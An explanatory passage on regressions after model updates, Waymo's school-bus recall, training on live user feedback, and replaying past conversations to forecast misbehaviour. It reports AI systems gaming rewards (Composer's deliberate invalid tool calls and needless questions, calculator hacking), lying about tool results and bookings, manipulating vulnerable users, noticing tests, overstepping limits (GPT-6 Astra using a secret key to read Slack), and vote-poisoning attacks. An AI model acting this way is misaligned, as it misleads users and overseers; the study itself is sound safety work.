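Regression rates vary widely on other tasks. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. The regression rate was 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, it was 4.8% with one grading method and 11.5% with another. A rollback can break more individual cases than the update did. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct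 judgements.

Flips may also cluster in one kind of work. *Eureka* (2024) compared Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found regression rates of about 15% on image questions in technology and engineering. The rate was 23%, by one measure, on book searches that required a person's name in the title. A customer who uses a model for only one of these tasks could find an update much worse than its average score implies.

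Changes to the harness cause flips too. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined the effects of replacing a retriever, the software that finds passages for a model to read. When the new retriever missed relevant passages that the old one had found, the model's answer went from right to wrong in 15% to 21% of cases. In most of the other cases, the answer had already been wrong. These right-to-wrong changes affected about half a percent or less of all the questions for which the old retriever had found useful passages, so a team could easily miss them in an average.

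Developers can reduce flips by training a new model partly to imitate the old one's outputs, or by running both and choosing between their answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to overcorrection. Its method lets a model decline questions that have no answer, and sets the threshold for declining based on how many previously correct answers the model would lose. The shop could similarly reject any refund fix that breaks more than an agreed share of its full-price questions.

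Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In five updates to small open models, they looked for warning signs such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No sign worked best everywhere. Of the three examples they highlight, only one showed a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The old model also gave wrong answers to some requests the new one had got right. Keeping a second model loaded for this seems hard to justify, except perhaps where a new mistake would have serious consequences.

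### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo can update its whole fleet within days, so its 2025 recall is a useful test of a fleet-wide fix. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

The failure came from a new software release interacting badly with an existing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The release, dated August 20, 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that some cars moved because the new predictions led them to calculate that they were blocking the school bus.

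Monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. By November 17, eight weeks after the first case, every affected car had software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. The company reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

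The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile been collecting video from cameras on its buses. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between August 19 and November 14. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours and that the company refused. In a November 24 email, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had paused its cars at those hours, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

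The violations continued after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. An assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning".

The district's counts do suggest an improvement, though. It recorded about 1.5 violations a week in the autumn, then five in the nine weeks to mid-January, a period that included school holidays. By early March it had issued 25 tickets in total. If each violation led to one ticket, there was only one more violation in the roughly seven weeks after mid-January. These numbers are small, and they depend on how often Waymo's cars met Austin's school buses.

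At least one of the later violations had a different cause from the recalled fault. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

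The November fix had changed how the car ranked two goals, and it couldn't correct a remote assistant's wrong answer. The cars may also have had trouble recognizing the buses' signals. In December Waymo collected data on the district's buses, and it told The Independent that this covered different light patterns and conditions. A regression test that checked only whether the car still drove off to avoid blocking a bus could pass while the cars kept breaking the law for other reasons. The test should cover the whole task of waiting for a school bus, including the remote assistant's part.

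NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a later recall that involved a similar conflict between goals. The cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The school bus fix dealt with one bad ranking of goals, and there was no reason to expect it to correct others.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the school bus fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has had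 no citations since March.

Most of the incidents came after the update, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, while almost a year had passed since then by the time of the query. Even if the weekly rate had fallen by half, the later period could still contain most of the incidents. So many later incidents are still hard to reconcile with a complete fix. In Austin most violations came before the update, so NHTSA must be counting many incidents from other places, or ones that never led to a ticket. Bot Mutiny stresses that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, but if NHTSA decides the fix fell short, it can demand a new or wider recall.

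## Training directly on feedback from users

Most fixes begin when a person notices a failure and decides what to change. A developer can also turn users' reactions into a reward signal and let training make the changes. This is reinforcement learning from live use, and it runs in a cycle:

1. One version of the model serves users, and the software records how they react to its outputs.
2. A program converts the reactions into rewards.
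3. Training adjusts the weights to earn higher rewards.
4. The developer tests the new version offline and releases it if the tests show no serious regression.
5. The new version serves users, and the cycle repeats.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has described two systems trained this way. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

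Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only when p is above that threshold. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

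Training then uses a policy gradient, a formula for the change in the weights that would raise the average reward. Let s be the situation (the code on the screen), a the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), R the reward, and π(a|s) the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. The formula is

∇J = E[R × ∇log π(a|s)],

where J is the average reward, ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each weight, and E is an average over many situations and the actions the model takes in them. Moving the weights in the direction of ∇log π(a|s) makes action a more likely. An accepted suggestion therefore pushes the weights towards repeating it with a strength of 0.75, and a rejected one pushes them away with a strength of 0.25. Training adds up these pushes and takes a small step.

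The average is correct only if the actions come from the version that training is about to change. Suppose the old version often suggested renaming a variable, users rejected those suggestions, and an update made them rare. The old records would contain many rejected renamings and little about what the new version suggests instead. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting old examples, but the estimates become noisier as the versions differ more. Cursor instead releases each new version and collects new reactions to it. When Cursor described the system, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

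The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had originally accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen from 75 to about 54.

Meta found a similar benefit from recent data in its AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier ones. In an A/B test, active users engaged 10.6% more with the copy trained on recent prompts, and it scored 1.6% higher on how widely people used it. Both copies wrote new replies during training,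 so the test measured the value of recent conversations rather than recent replies.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described using this method on Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Coding models usually train in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Live training avoids the need to simulate the user. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, updates the weights and tests the new version. The company could release a version as often as every five hours.

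An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor measured its own product and published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. The first two measures also resemble the user reactions that Cursor used as rewards. If they were part of the reward, their improvement is weak evidence that the code got better, just as GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings were weak evidence that its advice got better.

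The speed also makes faults harder to trace. A five-hour cycle can produce more than 30 versions in a week, but the faults in Claude and Codex took weeks to find. By the time users complain, the version that caused the problem may have been replaced long ago, and rolling back to one without the fault could discard dozens of updates.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Cursor's model Composer did this with tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. Trying the task earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a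 discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

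Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with live users than in a simulation. A programmer who wants working code will be unhappy with a trick, so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report. This is a good argument for code, which people soon run, but it's much weaker for advice that users can't check, such as the shoe shop's false promise of a refund.

A single reward for a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong, because one failed tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes a more precise method. Engineers insert a short hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and record the model's new probabilities for its next words. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, for that step only. Reward hacking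 continued in simulated tasks, though. When Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature removed from a program, it once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

### When approval outweighs quality

Developers usually combine user approval with other rewards, and the weights can determine which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on quality alone, but if quality and approval are weighted equally, the flattering answer scores 0.75 and the candid one 0.60.

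If a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9, the reward depends on how the two measures are weighted. When approval has weight w and quality has the rest, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, so approval can decide the result while counting for less than a third of the reward. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's April 2025 update carried this risk.

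Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured this tradeoff on Meta's chatbot, where users can react to a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and added its score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In the live test, each version received at least a million prompts.

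| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

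Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high. In the example above, a minimum helpfulness score of 0.7 would rule out the flattering answer however much users liked it. This works only if flattering answers get low helpfulness scores.

### Manipulation learned from ratings

Training a model on user approval can also teach it to manipulate users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

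In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use, and the model had hints about each user's character. Some users were vulnerable and approved when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it led the model to switch from lying about the booking to a subtler tactic, talking users out of making one.

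These experiments show what a model can learn from user approval when the reward favours manipulation, but they don't show how often that happens in a real product. Another model played the users, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The models are also old now.

A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the results depend heavily on the setting. It adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models, with vulnerable users making up half of each group. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In the other two settings, which covered advice on risky behaviour and political questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). The differences came partly from whether the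 prompt cast the model as a therapist and how openly it described the user's weakness. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer to train on approval.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the training method gives some protection against learning harmful behavior. The 2024 experiments picked the highest- and lowest-rated conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. The newer method compares five replies to the same prompt and can reinforce only what the model already tends to write, so a model that starts out safe is less likely to discover a harmful way to earn high ratings. Training on replies from other sources bypasses this protection, which is another reason to use replies from the current version of the model.

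Evidence from real users suggests that ratings can favour potentially harmful conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Training a model to maximise those ratings could therefore encourage behaviour that creates these risks, though the finding doesn't show that Claude learned it this way.

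### Missing, late and false feedback

Most users never rate anything. Only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart, and hearts clustered in areas such as companionship and personal writing. Suppose 10% of messages come from emotional chats, and 0.55% of those receive hearts, compared with 0.05% of other messages. The overall rate would be 0.1%, but emotional chats would supply 55% of the hearts, so they would influence training on hearts more than all other messages combined.

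Developers can learn from users who give no rating but keep talking. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method that compares a model's original reply with the reply it would have given if it had seen the user's next message. If the user writes "I asked for a shorter version", the model is likely to write a shorter one in hindsight, and training moves its original behaviour in that direction. Models trained this way on WildChat conversations improved on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without losing other abilities. The method can't use replies that get no response from the user.

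Delayed consequences are a harder problem, because an answer can please someone now and harm them next week. *RLHS* (2025) tested this in a simulated marketplace where a chatbot advised shoppers. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the shoppers' real benefit and encouraged false claims, such as saying a product had 8K resolution when it didn't. Simulating what happened after the purchase, and collecting the rating then, made the chatbot more truthful and raised the shoppers' benefit. In the shoe shop, this would mean rating the refund answer after the customer had tried to return the boots. The method needs an accurate simulation of the consequences, which is easier for a faulty purchase than for advice about a marriage.

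Some users may also give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could change a small model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and votes. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, so a large user base may offer less protection than it seems to.

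The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Invented facts and false news mostly did not appear, and in one test with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of its open-ended answers when 200 of 2,000 votes were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues tested open models, so the safeguards of commercial systems might have stopped the attack. A developer can limit how many votes from one account count towards training, though an attacker can open more accounts. Fast training cycles also leave people less time to inspect the votes.

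### Which signals have held up best

Meta's engineers found thumbs-up reactions and continued conversations useful, but too easy to game as direct rewards. People often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the signal favoured long answers over questions, the opposite of the error Composer's reward had produced. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common.

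A learned reward can be misleading, as it was for the twelfth version of Meta's character model. The reward model trained on user traffic scored this version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. They use trained annotators' preferences as the main reward, and users' reactions only to help choose training examples. Their goal is still engagement, which can rise without users being better off.

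*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared training a video recommendation system directly on users' behaviour with training it on a learned reward model. Watch time rose by 0.610% with the direct signals and 0.537% with the reward model. Viewers produce these signals constantly, and the signals closely match what the company wants to increase. A chatbot's developer wants correct and useful answers, which clicks measure much less directly.

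For assistants, the most reliable signals so far come from what people do with an output after they have had a chance to test it, such as keeping an edit in their code. Flattery affects these signals less than it affects hearts or thumbs-up ratings, but Composer's needless questions show that models can also game a reward based on edits.

Reactions are also more reliable as a measurement than as a training target. Across ten Meta models that hadn't been trained directly on hearts, the Love reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that users gave. But training hard to raise those scores produced needless goodbyes. A developer can therefore hold some signals back from training and use them as a check. The shoe shop could train its chatbot on whether customers needed to ask again, and keep complaints at the returns desk as a separate test.

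## Replaying past conversations to test the next model

Developers can use live conversations to test a model as well as to train it. In June 2026 OpenAI described deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model rewrites the replies in past conversations so that the company can estimate how the model will behave in use. The prompts come from ordinary users and appear in their usual proportions, so developers can forecast how often a failure will happen, which they can't do with a regression test built from a single failure.

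### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the shoe shop's supplier offers a new model. The shop picks 1,000 customer messages at random from last month's chats, deletes everything after each one, and has the new model write the next reply. One of the messages is the question about returning sale boots, so the shop learns what the new model would have told that customer without anyone relying on the answer. If 12 of the 1,000 replies misstate the refund policy, the shop can expect about 1.2% of live replies to do the same.

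Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's version in five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
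4. Write fixed instructions for an AI judge for each kind of misbehaviour, and count the replies it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judges on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

A forecast of 20 violations in 100,000 replies can be checked against live use and found wrong. Most tests before release produce results that can't be checked this way, such as a score of 90% on a set of difficult prompts.

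The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The team left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

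The judges looked for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before releasing it, but the main results come from a later set. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. It then corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the method look less impressive. All the GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore predictions of results the team hadn't seen, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

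### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy by multiplicative error, the larger of two ratios:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. A ratio treats rare and common behaviours alike, but it does not work when a count is zero, so the team estimates each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N is the number of replies.

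The median error was 1.5, and OpenAI puts the errors in the tail at roughly ten times that size. These five results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, give an idea of the range:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
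| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The result for lying about tools is the best argument for the method. The simulation forecast a threefold rise, and the rate did rise. A developer who had that forecast before release could have investigated the cause and delayed the launch. However, the simulation also forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and it rose instead.

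For a release decision, the direction of a change often matters more than the exact rate. In 13 cases, the live rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's collections of difficult prompts got it right in seven, barely better than chance. Including other kinds of misbehaviour, which the prompts don't cover, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes that large.

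Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods disagreed on only five. The simulation was right in all five, but three of them concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts. Those prompts therefore predicted no change, which counted as wrong. When the live rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine, so neither was much better than chance.

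A much simpler forecast, which assumes that every kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was under the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66; researchers usually want a value below 0.05). The simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

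The simulation is still more useful than assuming no change, which can never predict a rise. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so developers can't use the simulation's good results on large changes to decide which forecasts to trust.

OpenAI had already published some of its estimates at launch in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected the live rate to be lower because ChatGPT has safeguards beyond the model's training. The study later measured a live rate of 63 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's live rate of 56 would have been a better guess, but the estimate was off by a factor of less than 1.4, which is small for an event this rare.

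### Calculator hacking

The only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the study period was GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, in which the model did calculations in the browser and presented them as searches. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, so the model probably learned it because training rewarded the appearance of a search.

The team later simulated GPT-5.1's release with conversations from GPT-5 and ran its automated audit on the replies. It concluded that the audit would have surfaced calculator hacking before release. The old conversations contained no examples of calculator hacking, so the new model must have produced it in response to ordinary requests. OpenAI didn't catch the fault this way at the time, and Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence" because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

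The method then did badly on the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast that calculator hacking would fall from 11 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the live rate rose to 35.2. That was about 21 times the forecast and the largest error for that model. OpenAI already had a judge for this exact fault by then, so the error wasn't due to a failure to look for it.

An audit for unknown faults is harder to assess because nobody can count what it missed. The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team assumed that the audit would notice any fault that appeared at least ten times. A fault that occurred once in 35,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations, with a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times.

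A test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Engineers took a similar monitor, which grades the severity of coding agents' conduct from 0 to 4, and deleted a known kind of misbehaviour from its instructions to test whether it would still flag such cases as if they were new. The monitor gave 95% of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of the severity-3 cases.

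### An imperfect copy or changed users

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. The researchers separated these causes by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2.

Suppose a fault occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in live use. The model produces it 10 times per 100,000 when it reruns its own conversations, and 15 times when it runs on older conversations. The rerun uses the right model and the right conversations, so the gap between 10 and 30 must come from the simulation, which underestimates the rate by a factor of 3. The change in conversations raises the estimate from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5 in the opposite direction. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by only a factor of 2, which can make the forecasting process look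 more accurate than it is.

In the real data, a perfect copy of the live product would have cut the worst error for GPT-5.4 from 21 to about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. OpenAI also suspects that removing identifying details to protect privacy led the judges to wrongly flag some replies as fabricated facts.

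This is good news for the method because engineers can improve a simulation. They can't collect next month's conversations in advance, but they can use the latest ones. The study sampled conversations from the whole period each older model was in use, and the researchers now think sampling from the most recent weeks would have been better.

Changed conversations may have a larger effect for other releases, however. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products that people used in similar ways. If a new model could book flights, the old conversations would contain few requests to book one, and replaying them would provide little evidence of how the model handles such requests.

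### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than traditional tests do. When GPT-5.2 sorted records of its own work into tests and real use, it labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. The real conversations it mislabeled mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

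The model's written reasoning shows the same pattern, both in remarks about being in an alignment test and in "metagaming" (any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model).

| Source of the records | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.2% | 76.0% |

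OpenAI reports elsewhere that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replaying past conversations produces very little of this awareness, which is an advantage, at least for chat.

### Agents and their tools

An agent that writes code may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. The shoe shop would have a small version of this problem. If its chatbot looks up the customer's order during a replay, it may find that she has already sent the boots back. If the chatbot can issue refunds, it could refund her a second time during the replay.

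OpenAI therefore has another language model play the part of the tools. To test this, it took about 120,000 coding tasks that its own employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex, and replayed the last stage of each with GPT-5.5. The model that simulated the tools had four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it could repeat the result when the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
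- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge was then shown a real record and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated record half the time. It picked the simulated record in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of the aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. The 49.5% figure is a strong result, but a better judge, or the agent itself, might still notice differences.

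In this simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehavior was minor, and severe cases made up 0.01% for both models.

OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for this kind of search for credentials, even though it received fewer flags in total.

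Sol was also a fairly weak baseline. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The two system cards don't make clear whether Astra behaves better than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI tracked six kinds of misbehaviour in the first and 11 in the second.

The simulation also became less realistic. With Astra, the judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time. The judge was a newer model, so it may just have been better at spotting the difference. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That is reassuring as long as models that recognise a test tend to mention it in their reasoning.

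### Public conversations for outside auditors

Developers can't hand private conversations to outside auditors, so Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three OpenAI models wrote new final replies for 100,000 of its conversations. The resulting estimates had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time.

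An auditor whose estimates have an average error of 2.44 can tell a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but can't reliably detect a 50% rise. That is enough for a rough check on a developer's claims. WildChat can also reveal a fault specific to one model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking was about as common in WildChat conversations as in live use.

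The collection is getting old, though, with conversations dating from April 2023 to May 2024. About two thirds of those in the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were just a single greeting. Estimates were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise in agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

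Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for replies that hide the model's uncertainty.

Public conversations also let anyone compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order closely matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). But agreement between two tests doesn't establish that either predicts live behaviour. OpenAI could check WildChat only against its own traffic. Other companies could run the same check on theirs and publish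 the errors without releasing any conversations. An auditor would also need access to the model before release, which still depends on the developer.

### Faults that a replay misses

A replay uses a random sample of past conversations, so it will usually miss failures rarer than OpenAI's limit of about one in 200,000 messages. Testers could replay a larger share of risky conversations and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This would find more of the rare failures, but only those that a past conversation can trigger.

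The simulation also stops after one reply. It can show a chatbot flattering a user once, but not how that flattery affects what the user writes next, or whether the user grows dependent on the chatbot over weeks. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. Because those estimates covered only how often single replies break a rule, the experiments provide little evidence about harms that build up slowly.

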